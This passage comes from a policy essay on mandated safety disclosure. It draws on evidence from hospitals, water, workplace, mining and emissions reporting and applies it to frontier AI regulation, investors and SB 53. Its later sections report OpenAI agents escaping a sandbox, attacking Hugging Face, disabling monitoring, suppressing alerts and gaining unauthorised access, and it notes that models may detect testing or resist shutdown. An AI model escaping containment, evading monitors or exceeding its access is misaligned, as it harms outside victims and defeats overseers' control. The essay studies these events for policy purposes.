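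The national result is also less certain than its size suggests. When Baker and colleagues left out suppliers with more than 10,000 customers and allowed for a more flexible relationship between size and violations, they could no longer detect an effect. Larger suppliers may have produced most of the improvement. States also fail to report some violations to the federal database, although they report health violations more completely than paperwork ones.

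Suppliers may also have made their records look better without making the water safer. Killing bacteria with chlorine creates by-products that may cause cancer, so a supplier could reduce bacterial violations at the risk of more by-product violations. The researchers found no sign of this, but by-product violations were rare and the government did not yet regulate some of the by-products. In earlier work, Bennear and other colleagues found that some suppliers timed or chose their water samples to avoid recording a violation. The national data could not show whether suppliers did this more once they had to publish the results.

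### Workers and neighbours

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety law, has far too few inspectors to visit every workplace. In 2009 it began sending local newspapers and trade publications press releases about employers it had given large fines. The cutoff for a press release was $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

The cutoff lets researchers measure the effect of publicity. Suppose that, in a region with the lower cutoff, OSHA fines one factory $39,000 and another $41,000. Their safety problems are probably about equally serious, and both were inspected and heavily fined, but only the second gets a press release. If other factories near the second one then become safer than those near the first, the press release is the likely cause. Researchers can approximate a randomized experiment by repeating this comparison for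 many fines close to the cutoff.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this design to study employers that the press release did not name. Those in the same industry and within 5 kilometres of the named workplace had 73 percent fewer violations afterwards, according to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked. The effect was smaller farther away but extended to about 50 kilometres. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to achieve the same improvement as one press release. This is partly because a press release can reach every similar employer in the area, while an inspection mainly affects the workplace inspected.

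When a newspaper criticized one factory, Johnson concludes, neighbouring employers improved to avoid costly reactions from their workers. The best evidence is that employers improved only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Investors would have had no obvious reason to respond only in heavily unionized areas. Local news coverage made the press releases more effective, so journalists seem to have carried the information to people who could use it.

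Customers may have mattered in some cases. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy cites a flavouring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer a week after OSHA publicized its safety violations. It also reports that company lawyers told a former head of OSHA that their clients feared the press release more than the fine.

Researchers can see a workplace's violations only if OSHA inspects it. If press releases change which workplaces get inspected, the inspected ones may not be typical, a problem Johnson addresses in an appendix. Later research suggests the concern is real. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, studied 554 press releases and a database of more than a million complaints to OSHA. After a press release, complaints about employers in the same industry and county rose by about 15 percent, and inspections rose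 by about 14 percent.

Inspectors also found more violations, which is compatible with Johnson's result. When more workers complain, inspectors look more often and in places where violations are more likely, so they can find more in total even while many employers are improving. Injuries fell over the following two years.

Heese and Leonelli provide more direct evidence that workers were part of the audience. After a press release, complaints rose about the kind of hazard it described, but not about unrelated hazards. The increase was concentrated in states with high union membership, and there was no significant increase if the news media ignored the press release. The effect also depended on whether the press release told workers how to complain. It was modest, at less than one extra complaint per press release for each county and industry, and it disappeared after about six months.

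Fracking companies inject water and chemicals underground to release oil and gas. From 2010, many US states made them disclose which wells they had fractured and what they had injected, usually with an exception for trade secrets. *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure* (Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon, 2023) compared water quality near wells before and after these rules. States adopted the rules at different times, so places where they had not yet started could serve as a comparison.

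A study of fracking disclosure rules measured particular salts that fracking can release into rivers and streams, and found that their concentrations fell after the rules began. Most of the improvement came from companies operating more cleanly, with fewer toxic chemicals and fewer spills, rather than from less drilling. The study is especially relevant here because the people at risk, as with frontier AI, were mostly not the companies' customers.

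The paper attributes the change to public pressure, and the effect was stronger where local people had the means to apply it, such as newspapers and environmental groups. But states did not adopt disclosure at random. A state worried about fracking might have tightened other drilling rules at about the same time, and companies might have responded to those rules or to the threat of more. Some operators were also publicly traded, so investors may have contributed.

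### How much of this applies to frontier AI

All five cases involve harms that happen often enough to be counted. The cases differ from frontier AI in other ways too, including who produces the information.

| Setting | What outsiders could see | Who produced the information | How many could be compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin hospitals | Deaths and complications | An employers' cooperative, from state records | 24 in the public report |
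| Pennsylvania surgeons | Deaths after bypass surgery | A state agency | Heart surgeons across the state |
| Water suppliers | Violations of legal limits | Suppliers, under federal testing rules | 517 in Massachusetts; 46,900 nationally |
| Workplace safety | Serious violations and fines | Government inspectors | Many similar workplaces in each area |
| Fracking | Wells and chemicals used; water quality nearby | Companies for the chemicals; public monitoring for the water | Thousands of wells |
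| Frontier AI | Promises, test results and descriptions of safeguards | Mostly the developers themselves | A handful of companies |

To see how much the rarity of catastrophes matters, suppose (with invented numbers) that each of five developers has a 1 percent chance of causing one in any year. There would be one catastrophe every 20 years on average, or one every 30 years if disclosure cut the risk by a third, as it apparently did for water violations. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need more than 2,000 years of records from before the law, and as many from after it, to have a good chance of detecting that improvement.

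Developers and their audiences, like researchers, may struggle to tell whether a safeguard works. A hospital that adopts a new procedure for haemorrhage will find out fairly soon whether fewer women bleed dangerously, but an AI developer that adds a safeguard against biological weapons may see no attacks with or without it. That makes it harder for the developer to learn from experience, and for outsiders to tell whether a reassuring system card reflects effective safeguards or luck.

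Researchers could instead measure what developers do, such as how many tests they run before release or how long they give outside evaluators. Disclosure will probably affect these activities more easily than it affects catastrophic risk, and researchers can observe them within a year or two. But the value of such measures depends on whether the activities reduce that risk. Nobody can check this for AI catastrophes the way Hibbard and colleagues could for obstetric care in Wisconsin. There, publicly reported hospitals whose obstetric ratings improved had an average of 5.7 improvement activities under way, against 2.6 at hospitals with no change.

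Near misses would be more informative, as they happen more often than disasters, but California's duty to report incidents leaves out most of them.

Another difference is that most of the disclosures in these studies were measured against an outside standard. The government decided how much bacteria was too much and what counted as an unsafe workplace. Even water suppliers, which had to test for named contaminants against legal limits, found ways to sample strategically. An AI developer sets its own thresholds and picks most of its own tests, so it has much more room to choose ones that its model will pass. This seems a more serious obstacle than the lack of a share price.

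Hibbard and colleagues suggest three conditions for public reporting to improve quality: wide distribution, the expectation of another report within a year or two, and a format that makes the best and worst performers immediately obvious. SB 53 does well on the second condition because developers must publish a report with every new frontier model. Reports are easy to distribute online, although posting a document is much less likely to reach people than printing it in the local newspaper. The law does badly on format because the developers' reports share no common scale.

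AI disclosure would also need different audiences. People near a fracking well know their water is at risk, and they can go to a county meeting. An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone, so no particular town or workplace has a special reason to organize against it. A developer may also give up a great deal by delaying a model while its rivals release theirs, whereas a water monopoly can spend a month fixing its treatment plant without losing customers to a competitor.

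But having only a handful of companies could be an advantage. Johnson found the largest effects among nearby employers in the same industry, who were the most likely to hear about a neighbour's bad publicity and imagine it happening to them. Every frontier developer would hear about a serious scandal at another one within hours. Their researchers often know each other and read each other's work, so professional pride could strongly motivate them even if the public paid no attention. However, Kolstad's surgeons were reacting to a score that showed how they compared with their peers, while safety researchers at AI developers mostly have to judge for themselves how they compare.

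The Wisconsin experiment also gives a reason to worry about incident reports and internal-use summaries that only officials see. Most hospitals that received poor obstetric scores privately took no action on haemorrhage. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers who sent the scores had no power over the hospitals, while a state office can pass information to other authorities. But if officials do nothing with the reports, a developer has little more reason to act on them than those hospitals had to act on their scores.

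OSHA's press releases worked differently, because the regulator itself named the offender, explained the violation in plain language and sent the story to local journalists. California's yearly report on AI incidents will be anonymous, so it can't have that effect. The attorney general could, by naming a company in a lawsuit and explaining what it had done wrong. Even if the court imposed only a small fine, other developers would learn which kinds of conduct could get them sued.

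## What does a share price add?

Hospitals, water suppliers and employers improved after disclosure, apparently with little or no pressure from investors. A company with traded shares faces the same pressures, and bad news can also lower its market value overnight. Three American disclosure programmes, on mine safety, greenhouse gases and toxic chemicals, give some idea of how much difference the share price makes.

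### Mine safety

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a provision to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The provision applies to companies that own an American mine and file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. These companies must list serious safety violations in their annual and quarterly reports. If inspectors find an imminent danger, the company must also announce it within four business days on a Form 8-K, the SEC's form for urgent news.

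The mine safety regulator had posted violations on its website since 2000, usually within a day of the inspection, but few people visited the site and it was hard to tell which parent company owned which mine. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared these companies' mines with other American mines. Because the violations were already public, the comparison measured the effect of putting them in front of investors.

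Relative to the other mines, violations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent and serious injuries by about 13 percent. Minor violations, which don't have to go in the financial reports, fell too, which suggests that inspectors weren't just recording serious violations as minor ones. But the coal mines produced about 7 percent less coal per hour worked, a loss that Christensen and colleagues put at 0.9 percent of revenue.

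Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 percent over the two days after a company filed an 8-K about an imminent danger, and by about 2 percent after its first one. Before the law required these filings, the same warnings appeared only on the regulator's website, and prices barely moved in response. Mutual funds also cut their holdings, especially funds that advertise socially responsible investment.

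It is less clear that investors caused the improvement. Several of the price results are only weakly significant, and three-quarters of the companies never had to file such an 8-K. The law also made senior executives sign off on their companies' safety records every quarter, which may have embarrassed them regardless of the share price. No unlisted mine owner got the same publicity, so nobody knows how one would have responded.

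### Greenhouse gases

Since 2010, the Environmental Protection Agency has collected emissions figures from every facility that emits more than 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide a year. It publishes the figures for each facility but doesn't limit emissions. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared power plants that had to report with plants that didn't, from 2004 to 2018. Emissions per unit of electricity fell by 7 percent more at the reporting plants. Some of these plants had listed owners and others belonged to governments or private investors, so the comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of the share price.

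| Owner of the plant | Fall in emission rate due to reporting |
|---|---|
| Listed company | 9.9% |
| Government or private investors | 6.0% |
| Company in the S&P 500 share index | 14.0% |
| Any other owner | 5.6% |

The difference between listed and unlisted owners could be due to chance, but the difference between S&P 500 companies and the rest is statistically significant. Yang and colleagues attribute it to pressure from shareholders. That may be right, but companies in the index are also bigger and better known, so they have more to fear from journalists and regulators. Even if the listed-unlisted difference is real, plants with unlisted owners achieved about three-fifths of the reduction that listed companies' plants did.

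Increases at other plants offset some of the reduction. Companies that owned both kinds of plant let emission rates rise by between 25 and 56 percent at the plants that didn't have to report. The estimate depends heavily on the statistical model, and the lower figure is only weakly significant. In the later journal version, Yang and colleagues conclude that there was no reduction at the level of the whole company.

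A frontier developer could similarly keep its published record clean by running its riskiest work on in-house models, which need no public transparency report.

### Toxic chemicals

Since 1987, many American factories have had to report how much of each listed toxic chemical they release. The EPA puts the figures in a public database, the Toxics Release Inventory, and first published them in June 1989. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton 1995) found that journalists were more likely to write about companies with higher figures, and that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day the figures were first published. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen 1997) found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases fell by more than 45 percent between 1988 and 1994.

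This is weaker evidence for market pricing than people often suggest, because the companies with the largest price falls may also have had the most pollution to cut, or the most to fear from regulators.

There is also a statistical problem, which Bui (2005) pointed out in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a study of oil refineries. The EPA released every company's figures on the same day, so if 100 oil companies' shares all fell 1 percent that day, a single rumour about the oil price could explain it. If the falls had instead come on 100 different days, each just after bad news about that company's own pollution, the news would probably be to blame. When Bui allowed for the possibility of a common cause, the falls in oil companies' share prices were no longer statistically significant.

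Refineries did become cleaner, but Bui found that much of the improvement was a by-product of ordinary legal limits on other air pollutants. Refineries also released less in states with their own targets for toxic chemicals. She thinks that if disclosure helped, it was most likely because state and local governments used the figures.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions factories reported with readings from EPA air pollution monitors, and found that large reported drops did not always show up in the readings. It also tested the reported numbers against Benford's law, a pattern in many natural collections of numbers in which about 30 percent begin with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. Guessed or invented numbers often don't follow this pattern, and the figures for lead and nitric acid didn't follow it either. Lead reporting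 became more accurate after the EPA tightened its rules in 2001, according to *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (2014).

Companies under scrutiny have more reason to misstate their figures. Gipper, Sampson and Shi (2026), in *Do Firms Manipulate Their Carbon Emissions Reporting?*, examined 480 public controversies over companies' climate records and found that the companies under-reported their emissions for the next four years. But a securities regulator can prompt companies to correct their figures. *Emissions Restatements after the SEC's Request for Public Input on Climate-Related Disclosures* reports that after the SEC asked for public comments on climate disclosure in March 2021, listed American companies corrected their past emissions figures more often, and by larger amounts, than private ones did.

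AI has no equivalent of the EPA's monitors. If a developer's published test results improved after it went public, outsiders would struggle to tell whether its models had become safer or its reporting had become more flattering.

### Anthropic joins the stock market

Google and Meta have been publicly traded for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed in June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Anthropic followed on 19 November. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that OpenAI was also heading for a listing in September.

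Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and by the end of the first day of trading the market valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026). At that size, even small price movements involve far more money than the penalties in state law. If a safety disclosure lowered Anthropic's value by 0.41 percent, the average fall in the mining study, shareholders would lose about $7 billion, about 7,000 times SB 53's maximum fine for a violation.

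Anthropic's shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't replace the people in charge. A special class of share will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document that Anthropic had to publish before selling shares. The founders still have reason to care about the share price, because a low one would make it more expensive to raise the money Anthropic needs for its spending commitments. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, but had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026).

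Anthropic's IPO filing has 335 pages, 93 of them on risk factors, compared with 38 pages of risk factors in SpaceX's filing (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that models might resist being shut down or try blackmail (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). It also described an incident from September 2025 in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its Claude Code tool against roughly 30 targets and broke into a few of them (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*).

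According to Hindustan Times, an earlier draft acknowledged that models may detect when Anthropic is testing them, which places "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". The draft called safety work expensive but did not state how much the company spends on it.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger and makes Anthropic sound as much like a normal company as possible. The wording partly supports him. Anthropic warns that a serious safety incident at any AI developer could bring public backlash and strict regulation, which could hurt its business. Risk factors are meant to describe threats to the business, but this means that a disaster appears in the filing mainly as a threat to Anthropic's revenue.

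### What shareholders can sue over

Commentary in The State of AI argues that talking about existential risk used to have little downside for Anthropic, and was even good for its brand, whereas a company is legally liable for what it writes in a prospectus.

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares issued in a flotation can sue if the registration document contained an important false statement or was misleading because it left out a fact. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. For later statements, which could include a blog post or a system card, shareholders would usually rely on the SEC's Rule 10b-5. They would have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly and that this cost them money.

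If Anthropic had hidden a serious incident from investors who paid $83 a share, and the truth made each share worth $10 less than that, buyers of the 980 million shares could in principle claim $9.8 billion. Such cases usually settle for far less. The potential liability is a much bigger threat than SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

The threat also encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, since a shareholder can't easily complain about a risk the company disclosed. But a warning can also mislead. In a 2021 case against Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that investors could sue over a warning that described a security problem only as a possibility when it had already happened.

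Liability covers only facts that are *material*. Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) explain in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and that courts weigh both the probability of an event and its size. Strauss and colleagues examined 7,856 Forms 8-K that mentioned AI, filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Two-thirds of those they could classify were positive, and safety rarely came up.

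Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to add two standard disclosure items. Companies would report a material AI incident on Form 8-K within four business days, and each annual report would describe how the company tests its AI systems, who is responsible for them and which outside suppliers they depend on. The disclosures would be machine-readable, which would make companies easier to compare. The proposal is modeled on a 2023 cybersecurity rule, which they think has made companies report breaches faster and more consistently. They also want to make it harder for very large companies to stay private.

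SB 53 doesn't require an incident report if thieves copy a model's weights and nobody is hurt. That cybersecurity rule would probably still require a listed developer to tell its investors, because the weights are among its most valuable assets.

Investors might have little reason to care about a near miss, however, such as when a model deceives its developer but the company catches it in time, at no cost. The proposed item would then not apply, though SB 53 might. Strauss and colleagues' examples are mostly business problems, such as a model that misprices loans. The mining law seems a better precedent for catastrophic AI risk because it has no materiality test, so companies must report a serious violation even if no investor would care.

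### Whether safety news moves AI share prices

Nobody can yet confidently attribute a movement in Anthropic's share price to a safety disclosure. At the start of December, the shares had been trading for barely two weeks. They fell below the offer price within a week, according to Thomas Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (December 2026). By 4 December they were about 45 percent above it, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026).

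AI shares in general were also falling that autumn. The Nasdaq dropped 5.5 percent on 5 November alone, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (November 2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (November 2026), attributed the drop to worries about financing, the returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction.

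Against that background, an effect like the one in the mining study would be very hard to detect. If a developer's shares typically move by 4 percent over two days for reasons unrelated to safety, a researcher would need more than 350 disclosures to tell an average fall of 0.41 percent from chance. Christensen and colleagues started with 206 filings from dozens of companies.

Researchers normally subtract sector-wide movements from a company's share price change. If Anthropic's shares fall by 6 percent on a day when other AI companies' shares fall by 5, they attribute only 1 percentage point to news about Anthropic. But if investors think an incident at Anthropic will bring stricter rules for everyone, the other companies' shares will fall too, and the subtraction will remove part of the incident's effect. It is also hard to isolate the effect of a transparency report that comes out with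 the model it describes, because investors learn about the model's dangers and its commercial promise on the same day.

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, came close to testing whether investors care. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement said Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also criticized Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026). The center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

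Anthropic's shares rose 17 percent the next day. This doesn't show that investors ignored the statement, because a first-day rise largely reflects how cautiously the banks set the offer price. The complaints also rested on things investors could already have known. Some investors may have liked what they read, since a company that won't pause on its own is less likely to lose sales to its rivals.

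### What investors leave out

Investors have good reason to care about lawsuits, lost customers and new regulations, because all of these reduce profits. Harm to strangers affects the share price only to the extent that the company has to pay for it. Because shareholders can lose no more than they invested, the price can leave out most of that harm.

Suppose a developer worth $1.75 trillion has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage to other people and bankrupt the company. The expected harm to others is $10 billion, but the expected loss to shareholders is only $1.75 billion. A $5 billion safeguard that removed the risk would be well worth it for society but not for shareholders. A worse catastrophe would widen the gap, because the shareholders' loss would stay the same.

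Some investors care about more than Anthropic's profits. Funds that advertised social responsibility sold mining shares most heavily. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money if a catastrophe damaged the rest of the economy, so it might want the safeguard even if it reduced Anthropic's profits. But such a fund would have little power to insist on it because the founders control Anthropic.

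Investors may also punish caution. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* suggests that if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first, stock market analysts might decide that Anthropic was too slow and too safe. Anthropic has given them grounds to think so, since by Mowshowitz's reading it told investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. If Anthropic later announced a delay to a model because of a worrying test result, the news would reassure the people most concerned about safety, but the share price might well fall.

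## What do regulators and legislators do with the information?

Officials can make a developer change its conduct even if its investors don't want it to. Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to monitor its models constantly during dangerous tests. If it switches off the monitoring at weekends, an attorney general can sue it for breaking the promise. If it reveals that a model escaped during a test, investigators can demand its internal records to find out how. And if several developers report similar escapes, legislators can make them all meet the same standard.

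To enforce a company's promise, officials need to know both what it promised and what it did. SB 53 makes the promise public but gives officials no routine way to check whether the company kept it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Officials need less information to open an investigation, because they can start from a suspicion and use their legal powers to collect evidence. Legislators need enough votes to pass a law, but they don't need to prove that any particular company broke an existing one.

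### What the agencies can do

California divides the work between two agencies. The Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes, receives the confidential reports but can't fine a developer or order it to change anything. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, can subpoena documents and ask a court for penalties and orders. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general write rules on the law's definitions, but legislators removed that power from the final version, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

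The EU's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, receives developers' reports and supervises the developers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

| | California's attorney general | California's Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office and Commission |
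|---|---|---|---|
| Information received | Whatever developers publish, plus incident reports that the emergency office chooses to share | Incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Frameworks, model reports and serious incident reports |
| Power to demand more | Subpoena | None under SB 53 | Requests for documents and access to the model |
| Power to fine | Through a court, up to $1 million per violation of SB 53 | None | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
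| Power to restrict a model | Only if a court agrees | None | Yes |

A developer with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion in Europe, which is 1,500 times the most California can seek for one violation of SB 53.

The agencies also need people who can understand a system card. In 2025 the European Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them promote the use of AI or fund research instead of supervising developers. Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to the lawyers Hirst and Hossain in *California Continues to Lead on AI With New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. His complaint against OpenAI lists eight of his office's lawyers. The emergency office has hired at least one AI policy researcher, Michael Chen, but hasn't made clear how many of its staff work on AI.

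Bonta has been the most visibly active. In January 2026 he announced an investigation into sexual images that people made with xAI's model Grok, and in September he opened one into OpenAI. No fine under SB 53 had become public by early December, although a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had accused OpenAI of violating the law. Little is publicly known about what the emergency office has done with any incident reports it has received, or what the AI Office has done with the documents developers send it. Both receive most of their information in confidence, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August.

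### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased, in a *sandbox*, a computing environment that was supposed to be isolated. Without being told to, the models got out, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own), according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. By its account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI announced the incident publicly on 21 July.

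OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". It promised stronger controls on its agents, more isolated test environments and much more spending on stopping misbehaviour quickly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack to the state. Under the law, a loss of control or a theft of model weights must be reported only if it causes death or injury, and none were reported. The damage also seems to have been far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

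The remaining category, for models that deceive their developer, is harder to rule out. A lawyer could argue that the category applied when agents escaped a sandbox and then attacked another company unnoticed. That argument would depend on how the agents got out and what they did to avoid notice, and OpenAI would have been the first to decide whether the law applied. Incident reports are confidential, so the public can't tell whether OpenAI filed one.

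CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* calls SB 53's threshold high and reports that advocates of stricter regulation want to lower it to cover more incidents like this one. Suppose, for illustration, that one escape in 1,000 kills somebody. If developers reported only fatal escapes, the state would receive its first report after an average of 1,000 escapes, but if they reported every escape, officials could start looking for the cause after the first.

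### California sues OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month. His *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. No court has tested his allegations.

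The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it develops and tests models. According to the complaint, OpenAI said it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in secure sandboxes with robust monitoring. Bonta alleges that it instead deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, broke its own internal policies, and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped. He also claims that letting the agents enter other organizations' systems without permission was unfair competition.

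The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a *public nuisance*, meaning something that harms or endangers a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that unsafe testing could harm companies, public bodies and people online more than it benefits society. This claim doesn't depend on whether OpenAI misled anyone, so a developer that openly announced that its sandbox was insecure could still create a nuisance.

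According to the complaint, OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these were not 80 cyberattacks like the one on Hugging Face. A loss of control could presumably be fairly minor. But some of the other incidents in the complaint sound serious. In June, OpenAI's models allegedly obtained non-public data from Australian government websites. In another case, agents allegedly got administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

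Bonta and OpenAI disagree about whether the company cooperated. Bonta says OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It says it has briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

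The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also says it published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. His point has some support, since CalMatters reports that agents from Anthropic also left their test environments and attacked outside websites, but a problem can be common and still be unlawful.

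### Why SB 53 is hard to find in the case

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute but not SB 53. The introduction, which sets out the main allegations, doesn't mention SB 53 either, and press accounts describe only the two claims. SB 53 could still play a part, because the state can use a violation of another law to show that a business practice was "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law. The allegation that OpenAI broke its own policies also resembles an SB 53 violation, but only if those policies were part of its published framework.

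Bonta may have had practical reasons to rely on older laws. SB 53's penalty section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025), provides for fines, but he wants the court to change how OpenAI works. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure test environments. Unlike the Unfair Competition Law, SB 53's ban on misleading statements also mainly concerns catastrophic risk, and OpenAI could argue that the Hugging Face attack did not involve that kind of risk.

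The older law sets a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and courts have some freedom in how they count violations. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation by both OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than SB 53 allows for a single serious violation. If it instead counted a misleading statement once for each of, say, a million Californians who read it, the penalty could reach $2.5 billion for each defendant. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct.

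Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order better monitoring and other safeguards. He said it could also produce a fuller account of what happened through *discovery*, the two sides' exchange of evidence before trial. Myrow adds that the public may learn much less if the parties settle before trial.

### Where the information came from

OpenAI doesn't seem to have filed an incident report that prompted an official to open an investigation, though people often imagine mandated disclosure working that way.

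| What the state used | How it came to light |
|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face told OpenAI, which then announced it |
| More than 80 losses of control | OpenAI told the attorney general's office |
| Agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI published this in October |
| Evidence that more capable models are harder to supervise | OpenAI published this about a month later |
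| Assurances that testing was safe | OpenAI's own public statements |

California's complaint against OpenAI includes both the research on supervision and the agents' interference with monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

It is unclear how voluntary some of OpenAI's disclosures were. OpenAI could hardly keep the attack secret once Hugging Face knew about it, and announcing it early let OpenAI give its own account first. In September, OpenAI also disclosed that its agents had interacted unexpectedly with Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau websites, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Bonta was already investigating by then, so OpenAI had reason to think the information might come out anyway.

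Mandated disclosure may have helped with the part of the case about OpenAI's promises, because a prosecutor can compare the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires with what happened. But OpenAI was making safety claims long before SB 53, and the complaint refers to warnings and assurances going back years, so Bonta could probably have brought much the same case without the law.

Bonta also had leverage over OpenAI that he doesn't have over other developers. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, it signed a binding agreement with him that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes reporting by Politico, says that Bonta's office had been "engaged with this incident since the start".

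Large developers send the emergency office confidential summaries of risk from internal use, and these might have been more useful. If OpenAI's summaries described the danger of agents escaping from its sandbox, the office had a warning before July. If they didn't, officials might reasonably ask how carefully OpenAI had assessed that danger. Outsiders can't tell which is true. Bonta may not have seen the summaries either, because SB 53 doesn't list them among the documents the office may share with other agencies.

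The lawsuit may also make developers less willing to publish bad news voluntarily. Suppose two developers each lose control of their agents 80 times. One publishes what it learned and gives the attorney general a count, while the other keeps quiet and no victim notices. The first is much easier to sue, even though it behaved better. OpenAI only partly resembles the first developer, because Hugging Face discovered the attack and Bonta says OpenAI withheld details. But other developers' lawyers will have seen that the complaint quotes OpenAI's own research against it.

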